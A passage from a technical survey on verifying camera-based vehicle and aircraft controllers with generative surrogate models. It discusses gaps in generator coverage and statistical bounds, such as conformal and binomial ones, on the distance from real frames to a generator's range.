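Diffusion models have a related difficulty. *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) tested them on data from grids of 9 to 900 Gaussian clusters. Ordinary models fitted the data worse as the number of clusters grew, while models that also received the cluster's label fitted even the largest grid well. A camera surrogate could receive a label for the type of vehicle, with a separate proof for each label. Five vehicle types in four kinds of weather would need 20 proofs, or about 21,000 GPU-hours if each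 took as much computation as the completed greyscale braking analysis.

A generator with too few latents misses some real images even when they form a single cluster. Suppose that brightness and road wetness vary independently, and that each can move the image by up to 1 unit, in perpendicular directions. The real images at one state then fill a 1-by-1 square, but a generator with one latent can produce only a curve through it. A curve of length ℓ comes within ε of an area of about 2εℓ, so covering the square with ε = 0.05 takes a curve about 10 units long. A network could learn a zigzag that long, but training is more likely to produce a short curve through the most common combinations, such as bright and dry or dark and wet. That curve misses bright sun on a wet road, when glare is worst.

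### Objects missing from generated scenes

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known demonstration that GANs leave out particular things. It used 10,000 generated images and 10,000 photographs of the same type of scene. A segmentation network labelled every pixel with one of 336 classes, such as "bed" or "person", and Bau, Zhu and colleagues compared the average area of each class in the two sets.

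A GAN trained on photographs of churches drew too few people, cars and fences. Among three GANs trained on bedrooms, the oldest drew too few beds and curtains. StyleGAN, the newest, got those right but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. Bau and colleagues measured the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where zero is a perfect match. The distance was 428 for the oldest GAN, 85 for the next and 23 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed by about 6, so even StyleGAN's shortfall was larger than sampling noise.

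These statistics show that a class is rarer than it should be, but not whether the generator can produce it at all. To find out, Bau and colleagues tried to reconstruct photographs that contained the missing objects. Searching over the latents of their 15-layer generator failed even on images the generator had produced itself. They therefore split the generator into early and late layers and searched for values to feed into the late layers. The late layers can produce anything the whole generator can, so if they cannot produce an object, the generator cannot either.

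The search starts with an encoder's estimate of the latents and then slightly adjusts the output of each early layer. On generated images, it recovered the pixels with an accuracy above 99 per cent. On photographs, people and fences were missing from the reconstructions. Bau and colleagues conclude that the late layers cannot produce these objects. This is a reasonable inference but not a proof, because the search is local and a penalty keeps the adjustments small, so it does not explore everything the late layers can produce. A verifier's lower bound on the distance would settle the question for a given photograph, if a verifier could handle a generator of that size.

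The generator left objects out entirely instead of blurring or distorting them. For example, it drew a plausible church with nobody in front of it. This kind of omission is especially serious for a braking system, because an image missing the stopped vehicle looks like a good picture of an empty road. Rarity does not fully explain the omissions. Bau and colleagues note that people are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the GAN omitted people more.

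The method would need some changes to work on the braking benchmark. A segmentation network trained on ordinary photographs is unlikely to work on 32×32 images, though CARLA can supply the true labels for its own frames. Glare and rain are not objects, so they would need separate measures, such as the share of saturated pixels.

### Estimating variety from duplicates

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many different images a GAN produces. They used the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. If a generator draws from N equally likely images, a sample of about 1.2√N has an even chance of containing a duplicate. The test is to draw a sample, have a computer pick the 20 most similar pairs, and have a person check whether any are effectively the same picture.

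Arora and Zhang found that, for two GANs trained on over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, a sample of about 400 generated faces had an even chance of containing a duplicate. They concluded that these GANs produced fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, which is less variety than in the training set. For a third GAN, trained together with an encoder, the sample had to be about 1,000 faces, which suggests roughly a million distinct faces. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training photograph, so the GANs had not simply memorised their data. Variety also grew with the size of the discriminator, as expected if small discriminators fail to detect that some kinds of face are missing.

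Results for individual classes can be much worse. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a sample of 500 aeroplane images had an even chance of containing a duplicate, but for cars a sample of 50 was enough. That suggests the GAN can produce about 2,500 distinct car images, although the dataset contains 6,000.

Many duplicates do not show that the range is small, because a generator may produce some images far more often than others. If it produces one image 10 per cent of the time and millions of others equally often, 20 draws will probably contain a duplicate, but a safety proof would still include the millions of others. Few duplicates are not evidence of coverage either, since a generator could produce a million different images of dry roads and none of wet ones. For the braking GAN, the most useful version of the test would fix the distance to the vehicle and draw latents only from the ±0.01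 box. If nearly all the images looked alike, the proof would in effect apply to only one image per distance.

### Rare cases in newer generators

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in image generation and avoid some of the problems of adversarial training, but they still have trouble with rare cases. *GRASP* (2025) reports that when common classes greatly outnumber rare ones, as in medical imaging, the generated images of rare classes are poor and lack variety. Its favoured explanation is that the common classes dominate the training updates. One proposed remedy is to start from heavy-tailed noise, which has more extreme values. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) tests this on CIFAR-100 images, with the largest class ten times the size of the smallest. The heavy-tailed models recovered substantially less of the rare classes than a standard diffusion model did.

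Making diffusion models faster can reduce their variety further. Distilled models learn to imitate a slower "teacher" in a few steps, which makes them the obvious candidates for a safety proof, because a verifier would have to bound every pass through the network. In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared five distilled image models with their teachers on four benchmarks, drawing 256 images per prompt. With one image per prompt, every distilled model scored higher than its teacher. When scored on the best of many images, the teacher overtook the distilled model in 16 of the 20 comparisons, because further draws from the distilled model mostly gave variations on the same picture.

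The loss of variety depended in large part on the training objective. Models trained to match the teacher's distribution lost the most. The standard objective for this is KL(Q‖P) with the teacher as P, the same direction that penalizes omissions only lightly in GANs. Models trained to reach the same endpoint from different stages of the teacher's denoising process kept more variety. Few-step video models showed the same pattern. The first kind of objective is therefore a poor choice for distilling a diffusion model for a safety proof, even if its images look better.

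Driving world models generate video that continues a camera recording. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them on 200 real recordings from US cities, using each model to generate 16 futures per recording. It compared quantities such as the gap to the vehicle ahead in the generated videos with the same quantities in what really happened. If a model's probabilities are right, the real value is equally likely to take any of the 17 places when ranked with the 16 generated values, so it is the lowest or highest in 2 cases out of 17, or 11.8 per cent. In the test, it was the lowest or highest in 28 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In one recording, which the paper uses to illustrate the failure, the vehicle ahead really braked, but it did so in none of the 16 futures from Orbis 2, the model that did best on this measure.

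This is strong evidence that the models underestimate variety on real roads, but not that braking is outside their range, because a seventeenth future might have included it. In *StressDream* (2026), 20 steps of optimising the initial noise produced a better match for five rare driving events, including a collision and a pedestrian crossing, than the best of 40 random videos. Rare content can therefore be within a model's range even if random samples hardly ever show it.

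Large models can also generate things that are scarce in ordinary driving data. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) includes generated scenes of a horse in city traffic and a snow-covered road at night. These selected examples show that the model can produce such scenes, but not how closely they match real frames. In *M4World* (2026), a model trained on regular driving data learned to generate a truck hauling trees after further training on a few clips. Adding the generated clips to a vehicle detector's training data improved the detector's recall on such trucks. So a few examples may be enough to fill a known gap.

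### A latent tied to the sun's altitude

The colour braking model of Akinwande and colleagues has one latent, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0° at the horizon to 90° overhead. Using this model, they verified that 4,677 cells are safe in the surrogate system for every altitude in that range, even if the altitude changes at every step.

The dataset contains 13,056 frames from 240 simulated drives in one CARLA town, with a fixed sun altitude for each drive. It is split by drive, with 150 drives for training, 40 for validation and 50 (2,487 frames) for testing. Successive frames are a twentieth of a second apart and nearly identical, so a random split by frame would have put near-copies of the training images into the test set.

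The table gives the root mean square error per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the equivalent Euclidean distance for a whole image. All the frames come from simulators.

| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | Error | Values per image | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Small network of Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.041 | 128 | 0.46 |
| Taxiing | Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 128 | 0.36 |
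| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 1,024 | 6.0 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 1,024 | 5.3 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 3,072 | 10.6 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 3,072 | 6.5 |

For the greyscale braking GAN, multiplying the error of 0.186 by √1,024 gives a distance of about 6. An allowance of ε = 6 would be useless in a proof because it would let 144 pixels change by half the brightness range. That is enough to erase a 12×12 block in a 32×32 image, and with it a vehicle quite close to the car. The world models have smaller errors, but an allowance of 5.3 would hardly be more useful.

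Akinwande and colleagues rendered each GAN image with the latents at the centre of their range instead of searching for the best match, so these are not projection distances and the true minimum could be smaller. It is probably not much smaller inside the proof's latent box, which allows each of the four latents only ±0.01, so that no point is more than 0.02 from the centre. To bring a frame from a distance of 6 down to 1, the image would have to move by 5 within that space, a rate of 250 per unit of latent distance. At that rate, a steady change in one direction would turn a completely black image completely white within 0.13 units. Much closer matches may exist in the full latent space, where training draws typical values around 1. If they do, the problem is the size of the box. The generator is public, so others could check this by searching both the box and the full latent space.

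The comparison between the surrogates is also uneven. Only the colour world model received the true sun altitude of each frame, so it had lighting information that the GANs lacked. The braking GANs' training data is unpublished, so some of their error may come from differences in the town, camera position or simulator version. In the taxiing task, the comparison favours the older network, which was trained on all 10,000 frames, including the test frames. The world model still had the lower error, which makes its advantage there more convincing.

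Akinwande and colleagues do not claim, based on these errors, that the proof holds for a real camera. They propose training on real camera data as a next step.

### What sun altitude leaves out

A named latent makes omissions easier to spot. Akinwande and colleagues list lighting and weather as the things that can change the picture in the braking task, but the only aspect of either in their latent box is the sun's altitude. The box leaves out night, rain, fog, wet tarmac, dirt on the lens, the look of the vehicle ahead, and the direction of the sun, which determines whether it shines into the lens. A frame taken through a dirty lens with the sun at 40° has a sun altitude well inside the box, but the generator may produce nothing like it.

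Coverage is not guaranteed even for sun altitude. The latent acts only near the end of the network, where it rescales and shifts eight feature maps and then the image itself. The state alone determines the feature maps, so at a fixed distance from the vehicle, the latent can only change how strongly each pattern appears. This suits overall changes in brightness and colour, but real shadows get longer as the sun sinks, and the model can imitate this only by fading fixed patterns in and out.

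The published error is an average over all sun altitudes, so it could hide large errors when the sun is low. If the 50 test drives are spread evenly between 0° and 90°, only about three have the sun below 5°. Because sun altitude is a named latent, it would be easy to report the average and largest error for each range of altitudes.

More named latents would help, but they need more data. If 240 drives vary only in sun altitude, they are less than half a degree apart, but a grid of four conditions allows only about four values of each. Rain would be easy to add because CARLA already has a setting for it, but someone would have to think of a less obvious condition, such as dirt on the lens, before adding it.

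## Statistical bounds on the distance from real frames to the range

Nobody can list every condition a generator may have missed, but a random sample of fresh frames can bound how common those conditions are. If 1,000 independently drawn frames all lie close to the generator's range, frames far from it must be fairly rare. The transfer theorem requires more, because every frame in a run must lie within ε of the range. Still, a bound on the share of runs that break this condition would turn a proof about the surrogate system into a probabilistic statement about the real one.

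### From fresh frames to a threshold

The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the generator, the latent box, the controller and the norm.
2. Collect fresh frames from the camera, together with the state at which it took each one. Frames that helped to train the generator or to choose the latent box do not count as fresh.
3. For each frame, search the latent box for the closest generated image at the true state, which gives an upper bound on the projection distance.
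4. Take ε from these distances, or choose ε beforehand and count the frames that lie beyond it.
5. Verify the controller on every image within ε of the range.

A poor search in step 3 can make the result less useful but not invalid. It overestimates some distances, which can raise the threshold taken from the ranked distances but never lower it. The guarantee concerns the true distance of the next frame, so that frame doesn't need a search. Searching longer on the frames with the worst matches also keeps the guarantee valid.

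One of the two ways to carry out step 4 is a conformal bound, which takes ε from the ranking. Suppose there are 19 calibration frames and one new frame, and that the 20 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new frame's distance is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the probability that it exceeds all the others is at most 1/20. For n calibration frames and a miss probability of α, ε is the distance with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that rank is higher than n, no finite bound exists. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, derive from this that a finite bound needs at least (1 − α)/α calibration scores, which is 19 for a 95 per cent bound and 99 for a 99 per cent bound.

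An exact binomial bound uses a distance ε from the range, chosen in advance. If a share p of all frames lie farther than ε from the range, the probability that n independent frames all lie within ε is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.3 per cent and n = 1,000, this is just under 5 per cent. So if all 1,000 frames lie within ε, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 0.3 per cent of frames from the same source lie beyond it. If one of the 1,000 lay beyond ε, the limit would rise to about 0.47 per cent.

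The probabilities in these two bounds mean different things. The conformal 95 per cent is a probability over the random draw of both the calibration frames and the new frame. If many teams each drew their own calibration set and then one new frame, at least 95 per cent of the new frames would be expected to fall within their own team's ε, but a particular team's ε might cover less than 95 per cent of new frames. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that with 100 continuous calibration scores and α = 0.05, the threshold has a 43.6 per cent chance of covering less than 95 per cent of new cases.

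A safety proof uses a single ε, computed once, so the binomial bound suits it better. The bound also holds when ε comes from the data. If ε is the largest of n independent scores, the probability that more than a fraction α of new scores exceed it is at most (1 − α)^n. Coverage of 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence therefore requires 59 scores instead of 19.

### Frames and whole runs

A braking run can last 238 frames. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so a miss rate of 0.3 per cent per frame could leave as many as 238 × 0.3, or 71 per cent, of runs with an uncovered frame. Holding that share to 1 per cent requires a miss rate of at most 0.0042 per cent per frame, and showing such a low rate takes about 71,000 independent frames with no miss. The controller in the taxiing task acts on only 16 frames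 per run, so 1,000 frames without a miss would limit the share to 4.8 per cent.

The union bound holds no matter how strongly the frames within a new run depend on each other. But the calibration frames must be independent, and the simplest way to ensure that is to take one random frame from each of 71,000 separate runs. At 11.9 seconds per run, this requires about 235 hours of braking.

Scoring whole runs takes far less recording time. A run's score is the largest distance of any of its frames, so a score of at most ε means that the generator covers the entire run. Each run counts as one data point, so the number of runs needed does not depend on their length, as Huang and colleagues point out for a similar score. If all 299 runs in a sample are covered, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of runs contain an uncovered frame. These 299 runs contain up to 71,162 frames,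 about as many as before, but take only an hour to record.

The table gives the limits on the share of braking runs with an uncovered frame when ε is the largest distance in the calibration data.

| Calibration data | Limit on average over calibration sets | Limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 frames, one per run | 24% | 71% |
| 71,000 frames, one per run | 0.3% | 1% |
| 19 whole runs | 5% | 15% |
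| 59 whole runs | 1.7% | 5% |
| 99 whole runs | 1% | 3% |
| 299 whole runs | 0.3% | 1% |

The full guarantee for whole runs assumes that the n calibration runs and the new run are independent draws from the same source, which includes the starting states, weather, road, camera and driving controller. It also assumes that the verifier has proved the surrogate system safe from every starting state, with an allowance of ε around each generated image. Under these assumptions, with confidence of at least 1 − (1 − α)^n over the draw of the calibration runs, the new run is safe with probability at least 1 − α. The safety probability covers everything that varies between runs, including the camera images, whereas the confidence figure from Ma and colleagues covered only the draw of starting states.

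The same 299 runs would support the same figure without a generator or a verifier. If the controller drives all of them without crashing, one can state with 95 per cent confidence that it crashes on at most 1 per cent of runs. The longer procedure therefore gives no better bound for a single controller tested on the road. Its advantage is that a careful human could collect the frames, so an untested controller never has to drive. After retraining the controller, the team could also rerun the verifier instead of repeating the drives. But both benefits depend on the calibration staying valid when the driver changes.

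### Dependence between neighbouring frames

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 consecutive frames are much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent ones. They fill just over four braking runs, and if light and weather stay constant within each run, they contain only about four samples of those conditions. If all four runs are covered, the share of uncovered runs could still be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

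Cai and Koutsoukos faced this problem when they built an alarm for unfamiliar images. They note that successive camera images are correlated in time, and that their test statistic would keep growing on a long sequence even under familiar conditions. They therefore applied it to short windows of 5 to 20 frames, which they treat as exchangeable because the frames differ in little besides noise. This is reasonable for an alarm but doesn't help with calibration, because a window of such frames is hardly more informative than a single frame.

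Conformal bounds often hold approximately when the data are somewhat dependent. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) cites a proof that the loss of coverage is of order √(t/n), where the mixing time t is roughly the number of frames after which a series no longer depends on its starting point. In the paper's example, the loss looked closer to t/n. With a mixing time of 238 frames and n = 71,000, these expressions come to about 5.8 and 0.3 per cent, ignoring unknown constants. A loss of 0.3 percentage points hardly matters when the target is 95 per cent coverage, but the union bound requires a miss rate of 0.0042 per cent, which is far smaller than either loss.

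The mixing assumption is hard to check. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, note that it may fail even for simple models with short memory, and they derive bounds on the coverage error without it. They also show that very strong dependence can give the observed coverage a non-Gaussian distribution, which would make the usual error bars misleading.

Run-level scores avoid the problem within a run but not between runs. If a team records all 299 runs on one sunny afternoon, the runs count as only one sample of the weather. To make a claim about a whole year, the team would have to spread the runs over randomly chosen days, ideally one per day.

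### A change of controller

The camera's images depend on where the vehicle goes, which depends on the controller. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) warn in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* that if engineers collect data with one controller and use that data to build another, the two will receive different distributions of images, and any statistical bound has to account for this. The braking benchmark has a mild version of this problem. Akinwande and colleagues recorded their simulated drives with the controller receiving the true distance to the obstacle. In use, the controller has to estimate the distance from the image, and if it overestimates, it brakes late and receives more close-range frames than the recorded drives contain.

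A common reply is to assume that a new controller changes how often each state occurs but not what can happen at a given state. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) makes this assumption about prediction errors. It divides the states into regions and calibrates a bound for each, with an extra margin because a new controller may also change how often each state occurs within a region. The same approach should work for projection distances, since a camera at a given place takes the same picture whichever controller is driving.

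The exceptions are pictures that depend on something outside the state. For example, hard braking tips a car's nose down, so with a controller that brakes harder, the camera would take pictures from a slightly different angle at the same distance and speed. The old calibration frames would not include these pictures.

### Changes of weather, place and camera

Conformal methods can allow for some difference between the calibration runs and later ones. A standard measure of this difference is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves for its own problem that a shift of at most ρ in total variation lowers coverage by at most ρ, and the same argument applies to projection distances. Suppose that 1 per cent of calibration runs and 10 per cent of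 winter runs were in rain, and that nothing else changes. Then ρ is 0.09, and the limit on uncovered runs rises from 5 to 14 per cent.

A team that expects a shift can calibrate more strictly. To keep the average miss rate at 5 per cent despite a shift of 0.03, it would calibrate for 2 per cent, which takes at least 49 runs instead of 19. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes such adjustments for a family of measures that includes total variation and for the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which also lets every score move a little. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance suits a change of camera. If a new lens adds at most 0.1 to every frame's projection distance, adding 0.1 to ε is enough.

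All these adjustments require specifying the size of the shift. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), such quantities are hard to evaluate, particularly in high-dimensional spaces, and this has held back the use of these methods in practice. Comparing the distributions of run scores instead of images is easier, because each run then contributes a single number. But that comparison needs runs from the new conditions, and a team with enough of those can recalibrate instead.

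No correction helps if the calibration data has no examples of the new conditions. In the braking crash that Cai and Koutsoukos simulated, the rain was heavier than in any of their calibration images, so ρ between the two kinds of weather is 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. Reweighting the calibration data also fails, because there are no heavy-rain frames to give more weight to.

### Validity on average and in each condition

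A model that leaves no more than 1 per cent of runs uncovered can still miss every run in low sun, if low sun is rare enough. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

Without assumptions about the distribution, an ε guaranteed to be valid at every exact value of a continuous quantity, such as the sun's altitude, would be too large to be useful. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem that, without such assumptions, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every value. This happens because a finite sample is unlikely to include a frame with the sun at exactly 12.34567 degrees, and the distances could jump at that altitude. For images with bounded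 pixel values, the equivalent of an infinite interval is an ε so large that it admits every possible image.

A weaker requirement is that the bound hold for every group that makes up at least a share g of all runs. Lowering the overall miss probability from α to αg meets this requirement, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they make up at most a share α of it. With α = 5 per cent and g = 10 per cent, this takes 199 runs. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that works for all distributions does much better. If glare affects one run in 1,000 and the miss probability within that group is to be 1 per cent, the minimum is 99,999 runs.

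A bound needs much less data if the group is named in advance. A team that records 99 independent runs when the sun is low can calculate a finite 99 per cent bound for low sun. Barber and colleagues also show that useful guarantees are possible for limited families of groups, such as all cases within a certain distance of a given one. But more groups require more data. A separate 95 per cent bound for each of the 16,384 cells in the taxiing benchmark would take at least 19 frames per cell, or about 311,000 in total.

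### An allowance the verifier can handle

If ε is the largest distance in the calibration data, a single odd frame can make it too large to be useful. In one ordinary simulated run, the autoencoder that Cai and Koutsoukos used reproduced a speed-limit sign poorly. The sign posed no danger to the car, but a similar failure in a braking generator would raise ε throughout the proof. A team could exclude the worst run, but it would then need 473 runs instead of 299 for the same guarantee.

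Verification is already difficult without an allowance. Cai and colleagues found it impractical to analyse more than three control steps as one network. When Akinwande and colleagues tried verification with that group's colour braking GAN, the problem did not fit in the memory of an H100 graphics processor, and an allowance at each pixel would add 3,072 inputs. In another version of the braking task, Geng and colleagues found that letting two latents vary by ±0.08 widened the pixel bounds far beyond what the camera produces, partly in background areas irrelevant to braking.

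Reversing the order of work avoids choosing an ε too large for the proof to succeed. The team first finds the largest ε for which the proof succeeds, and only then collects runs and counts how many contain a frame farther than ε from the range. The resulting bound may be disappointingly high, but it is always valid. For instance, if 30 of 299 runs contain such a frame, then with 95 per cent confidence at most about 13 per cent of all runs do. Verification would be the slow part because it has to be repeated for several values of ε.

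### Why a sample cannot bound the largest distance

These methods can only limit the share of runs beyond ε, whereas the transfer theorem allows none. A finite sample alone cannot establish that there are none. For example, one camera's frames might always lie within 0.5 of the generator's range, while a second camera's frames do the same except for one in a million, which lies at a distance of 10. A sample of 71,000 independent frames from the second camera has a 93 per cent chance of containing none of these outliers, and it then looks just like a sample from the first. Any method that puts the first camera's maximum distance below 10 will therefore usually make the same claim about the second, where it is false. Barber and colleagues trace impossibility results of this kind back to 1956.

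Resampling does not help to bound the largest distance. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing one, so no new sample can contain a distance larger than the largest observed, and about 63 per cent of them contain that same distance. Dean and colleagues point out that the bootstrap typically fails to give a consistent estimate of a maximum.

### What smoothness adds

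A finite sample can bound the largest projection distance if the distance is known to change gradually as the vehicle moves. Suppose that when the vehicle moves by one metre, the camera's image changes by at most A and the generator's images by at most B. The projection distance then changes by at most A + B. If every possible position lies within η metres of a photographed one, the largest projection distance anywhere is at most the largest measured distance plus (A + B)η.

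In the braking task, taking a frame every 10 centimetres over 60 metres requires about 600 frames and gives η = 0.05. With A + B = 2, the largest distance from a real frame to the range, over all positions, is then at most 0.1 more than the largest one measured. No probability is involved, so it does not matter how often each position occurs. The calculation assumes that the weather and scene are fixed. If a second quantity, such as the sun's altitude, also needs 600 values, the number of frames rises to 360,000, and a third raises it to 216 million.

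Dean and colleagues developed this approach for a perception network that estimates a vehicle's position from an image, not for a generator. They assume the network's error changes by at most S per unit of distance within some radius of each training state. The error at a new state is then at most the error at a nearby training state plus S times the distance between them. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables but does not depend on the number of pixels.

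The slope S has to come from somewhere. They propose taking dense samples around each training state and using the steepest slope observed, Ŝ, with a margin:

S ≤ Ŝ(1 + η/τ) + Lη/τ.

Here η is the spacing of the samples, L limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby states, and τ is a minimum distance from the training state to where the slope is steepest. With Ŝ = 2, L = 10 and η/τ = 0.05, the true slope is at most 2.6. But L and τ are also unknown, so the formula replaces one assumption with weaker ones, which matter less with finer sampling but are still needed.

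Their main theorem also deals with the change of controller, by designing the controller to stay near the data. Let R₀ be the largest error on the training data, a the distance the vehicle would stray from the training states if perception were perfect, and φ the extra distance it strays per unit of perception error. The error e is then at most R₀ plus S times the distance strayed, and the distance strayed is at most a + φe. Combining the two gives

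e ≤ (R₀ + Sa) / (1 − Sφ),

provided that Sφ is less than 1 and the vehicle stays within the radius where S applies. (The published formula omits the S in front of a.) With R₀ = 0.1 metres, S = 0.5, a = 0.2 metres and φ = 1, the error is at most 0.4 metres and the vehicle strays at most 0.6 metres. This requires no assumption that new frames follow the same distribution as old ones.

Dean and colleagues tested the design on synthetic pictures of a moving white circle and on 800×600 dashboard images from the CARLA simulator. Controllers that met the condition stayed near the training data, whereas standard ones drifted away until perception failed.

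Smoothness is plausible for a vehicle's position on an empty road, but much less so for everything else that affects a picture. The image changes abruptly when a car comes out from behind a building into low sun, and there is no gradual path from a van to a hatchback. Dean and colleagues treat the image as a function of the state alone, though they say many of their results extend to noise that has a limited effect on the perception network. They acknowledge that one of their perception methods, which matches visual features with stored images, may not be smooth when the matching fails.

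*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) makes a milder assumption, that the distribution of errors changes gradually from one state to the next. It gives more weight to calibration points near the current state, which yields a conformal bound that is approximately valid there. This gets around the impossibility theorem for individual states, but if the weighting is too narrow, very few points count and the bound can become infinite.

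### Studies that come closest

No published study appears to have carried out the full procedure of measuring projection distances on fresh frames, calibrating ε from them, and using ε as the allowance in a proof. Several studies have completed parts of it.

| Study | Images measured | Result for distances | Use in verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Training frames from a simulator | Share within each radius | Closed-loop proof, no stated allowance |
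| Cai and Koutsoukos | Fresh frames from a simulator | Conformal calibration of reconstruction errors | None; they raise alarms while driving |
| Wong and Kolter | Held-out images, some of them photographs | Averages | Certified image classifiers, not controllers |
| Ma and colleagues | Test images, some of them photographs | Averages | Closed-loop proof, allowance not reported |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Mostly held-out frames from a simulator | Averages, without a search for the best match | Closed-loop proof, no allowance |

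*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also verifies networks over a generator's range. It uses a theorem by Wong and Kolter to claim that each real altered image lies within a small distance β of that range. But β depends on the training loss, so it is not a bound calibrated on new images.

The closest statistical work is by Cai and Koutsoukos, who trained a variational autoencoder on 8,160 frames from the braking task and kept 2,040 others for calibration. For each new frame, the encoder produced several latent values, and they compared the resulting reconstruction errors with those of the calibration frames. In 200 simulated runs, an alarm based on this comparison detected all 92 with unfamiliar rain, usually within a second, and with the best settings it raised no false alarms in the other 108. Each reconstruction error is an upper bound on the squared distance from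 the frame to the decoder's full range. To use these errors in a proof, one would have to restrict the latents to a box, hold the state fixed and calibrate on whole runs. The autoencoder has 1,024 latents, far more than the generators in existing closed-loop proofs.

The 50 simulated colour drives that Akinwande and colleagues held out would be enough for a trial. If they were independent draws, we could be 95 per cent confident that at least 94 per cent of such drives fall within the largest distance among them. But the typical error on those drives corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 6.5, and a proof is unlikely to succeed with an allowance that large unless a search finds much closer matches. The taxiing task looks more promising, because the typical distance there is only about 0.36 and 1,002 held-out frames already exist. But those frames are spread fairly evenly over positions and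 headings, whereas an aircraft under a working controller is near the centreline most of the time. The 4.8 per cent limit would therefore not apply to the controller's runs without a correction for how often each state occurs.

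## Bounding errors in actions and trajectories instead of images

An image allowance counts every pixel that differs between a real frame and a generated one, even if the difference doesn't affect the controller. An alternative is to measure the change in the controller's actions or the vehicle's path when generated images replace camera frames.

### Predictions and paths of the taxiing aircraft

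Katz and colleagues made two such comparisons before starting their proof. Their controller estimates the aircraft's offset p (in metres) and heading error θ (in degrees) from the image, and a fixed formula converts these estimates into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

First they ran the controller on samples of X-Plane simulator frames and generated images, and plotted its estimates against the true values. The estimates were noisy in both cases, with a similar distribution of noise. Then they simulated taxiing from nine starting offsets, once with simulator frames and once with generated images. The paths looked alike, and every run stayed on the runway and ended near its centre.

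Under the formula, a difference between images affects the aircraft's path only if it changes at least one of the controller's two estimates, however large the difference is in pixels. If a generated image makes the controller overestimate the offset by 1 metre, the steering angle changes by 0.74 degrees. At the aircraft's speed of 5 m/s and wheelbase of 5 metres, this turns the nose by about 0.74 degrees per second.

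Katz and colleagues present the simulations as support for their safety claims, not as a guarantee. Similar noise in two samples does not show that the estimates agree frame by frame, because the controller could err left on a real frame and right on its generated counterpart. There were also only nine runs. Even if their starting offsets had been chosen at random, the two paths could still differ noticeably in up to 28 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence.

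### A conformal bound on path deviation

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Geng and colleagues use a four-step procedure to derive a statistical bound from the comparison of paths. Their generator is deterministic, with one image per state and no latents, so each starting state leads to exactly one surrogate path.

1. Draw starting states at random. From each, run the system once with the camera and once with the generator.
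2. Record the largest difference between the two states at any step of the run.
3. Take a conformal bound Δ from the ranked differences.
4. Enlarge the surrogate system's reachable set by Δ in every direction.

For a 95 per cent bound, a new run with the camera stays within Δ of its surrogate run with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The surrogate run lies inside the reachable set, so the camera run then lies inside the set enlarged by Δ. If the surrogate car provably stops at least 0.5 metres short of an obstacle and Δ is 0.3 metres, the car with the camera stops at least 0.2 metres short whenever the bound holds. If Δ is 0.6 metres, the proof is inconclusive.

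These experiments again used a simulator instead of a real camera. Three of the tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar) and swinging a pendulum towards upright (Pendulum). Geng and colleagues simulated 100 runs from each cell of starting states, using the simulator's own images, to find out which cells really satisfied the requirement. They then compared the verifier's results with the outcomes of these runs.

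| Task | Verifier's recall for the surrogate system | Verifier's recall after enlarging by Δ |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.852 | 0.130 |
| MountainCar | 0.964 | 0.941 |
| Pendulum | 0.929 | 0.646 |

Recall here is the share of positive cells that the verifier identifies as positive, not the share of real frames that the generator covers. Geng and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a positive cell satisfies the requirement or violates it. The falling figures suggest that it satisfies the requirement, since a larger reachable set makes it harder to prove that a requirement holds. On that reading, the verifier certified 85 per cent of the satisfying CartPole cells for the surrogate system, but only 13 per cent when the result also had to hold for the simulator's images.

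The true overhead may be higher, because in practice the reachable set was enlarged only at the final step. That is enough for a requirement about where a run ends, but a requirement that must hold throughout, such as never letting the pole lean more than 12 degrees, needs the enlargement at every step.

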